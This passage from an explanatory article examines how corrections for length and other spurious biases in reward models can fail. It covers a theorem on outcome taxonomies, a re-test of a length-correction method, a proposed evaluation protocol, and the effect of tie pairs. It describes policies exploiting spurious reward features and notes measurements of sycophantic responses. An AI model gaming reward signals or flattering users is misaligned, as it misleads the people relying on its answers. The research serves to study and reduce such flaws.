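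| Longer answers from the reference model are | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (correlation −0.4), equally confident | +0.2 | 0 | Success |
| Worse (−0.4), less confident (−0.4) | +0.2 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| Better (+0.4), less confident (−0.4) | −0.2 | +0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| Better (+0.4), equally confident | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |

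Removing the reward for length lets confidence rise if longer answers are less confident, because the reward had been holding confidence down. It also removes a reward for quality if longer answers are better.

The reward model and the correction are the same in all four rows. If the test answers come from other models, those answers and every score calculated from them are also the same, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Lamparth and colleagues likewise construct four reference models in their proof and keep everything else fixed. The proof covers any reward that is a single number, including one that a model assigns by following a rubric.

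The improvements Bharadwaj and colleagues reported, though real on their test pairs, therefore can't show what a policy trained on the corrected reward models would write. The same is true of most published results on reward models, since RewardBench and similar benchmarks use fixed answers. But the theorem shows only that reward models with identical scores can lead to different outcomes, not how often they do, and a reward model that matches human judgement more often may well produce better policies in most cases. The example also suggests that developers can, with little effort, measure the correlations in the reference model's own answers before training, which would give some warning of where the policy will drift. Such a sample would miss rare habits like the odd phrasing that appeared in one answer in 10,000.

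Published corrections have failed even after passing their own tests. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to the relation between length and score, then subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. That figure pools answers to different requests, but a policy has to choose between answers to the same request. Within single requests, the four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a stronger length preference than before. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four recent ones did so more strongly than before.

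Pooling answers across questions can mislead when hard questions get long answers with low scores. Length then appears to lower the score, so the correction adds a reward for length, even if the model already scores the longer answer to each question higher.

The re-test also covered mechanistic reward shaping. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers, quality improved with four of the five reward models and fell with the fifth.

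### What a convincing test would measure

Lamparth and colleagues propose that anyone who claims to have removed a bias should use the corrected reward model for a short run of reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several answers. They recommend reporting how this changes quality and spurious features besides the corrected bias, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two reference models from different families, because the outcome depends on the reference model.

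They should also report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example of a mild preference for lists, doubling the scores would raise the share of lists from 47% to 76% without changing accuracy on any ranking test.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is enough to determine which outcome in the taxonomy has occurred. The proof is short because the test measures exactly the quantities that define the outcomes. Those quantities are hard to obtain because nobody can directly measure the true quality of open-ended answers, so the researchers used accuracy on factual questions instead. They acknowledge that the test can rule out substitution only among the features on the list.

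Sycophancy is on the list partly because of a separate measurement. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length might favour them. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training run, which suggests that such a correlation is a reason to check for an effect but does not reliably predict one.

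Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning, and none reported enough to establish success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test. Another twelve showed that the policy's answers improved but did not report what happened to the other features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's quality. These gaps in the evidence do not show that the corrections failed, and some of the twelve may be complete successes.

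### Whether ties escape the objection

Ties don't make the model prefer short answers, whereas a length penalty set too high does. With ties, the model can also shift some of the weight it gave to length onto quality.

Another spurious feature can also take over some of it. Suppose good answers tend to be longer and contain more lists, people judge by quality alone, and the model again observes quality with noise. Length and the number of lists each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and half of the data are ties.

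| | Quality | Length | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Ties that differ only in length | 0.162 | 0.046 | 0.108 |
| Ties that differ in both, independently | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Ties that vary only length increase the weight on lists. The increase is small here, but it is substitution, and it occurs in the weights before any policy generates text. Ties that vary both length and lists reduce both weights. Ties therefore protect against substitution only among the features they vary, which is a good reason to develop the pairs built from different requests.

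The experiments leave the question open. In the hotel task, the ties varied every irrelevant attribute that the researchers had included, so the model had no others to rely on. In the emoji task, the ties varied only emojis, but real answers have many other features that a model could rely on. Both tasks measure which of two given texts a model prefers, not what it writes. The test that Lamparth and colleagues propose would require a model trained with ties to write its own answers, which would then be compared with those of a model trained without ties for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy.
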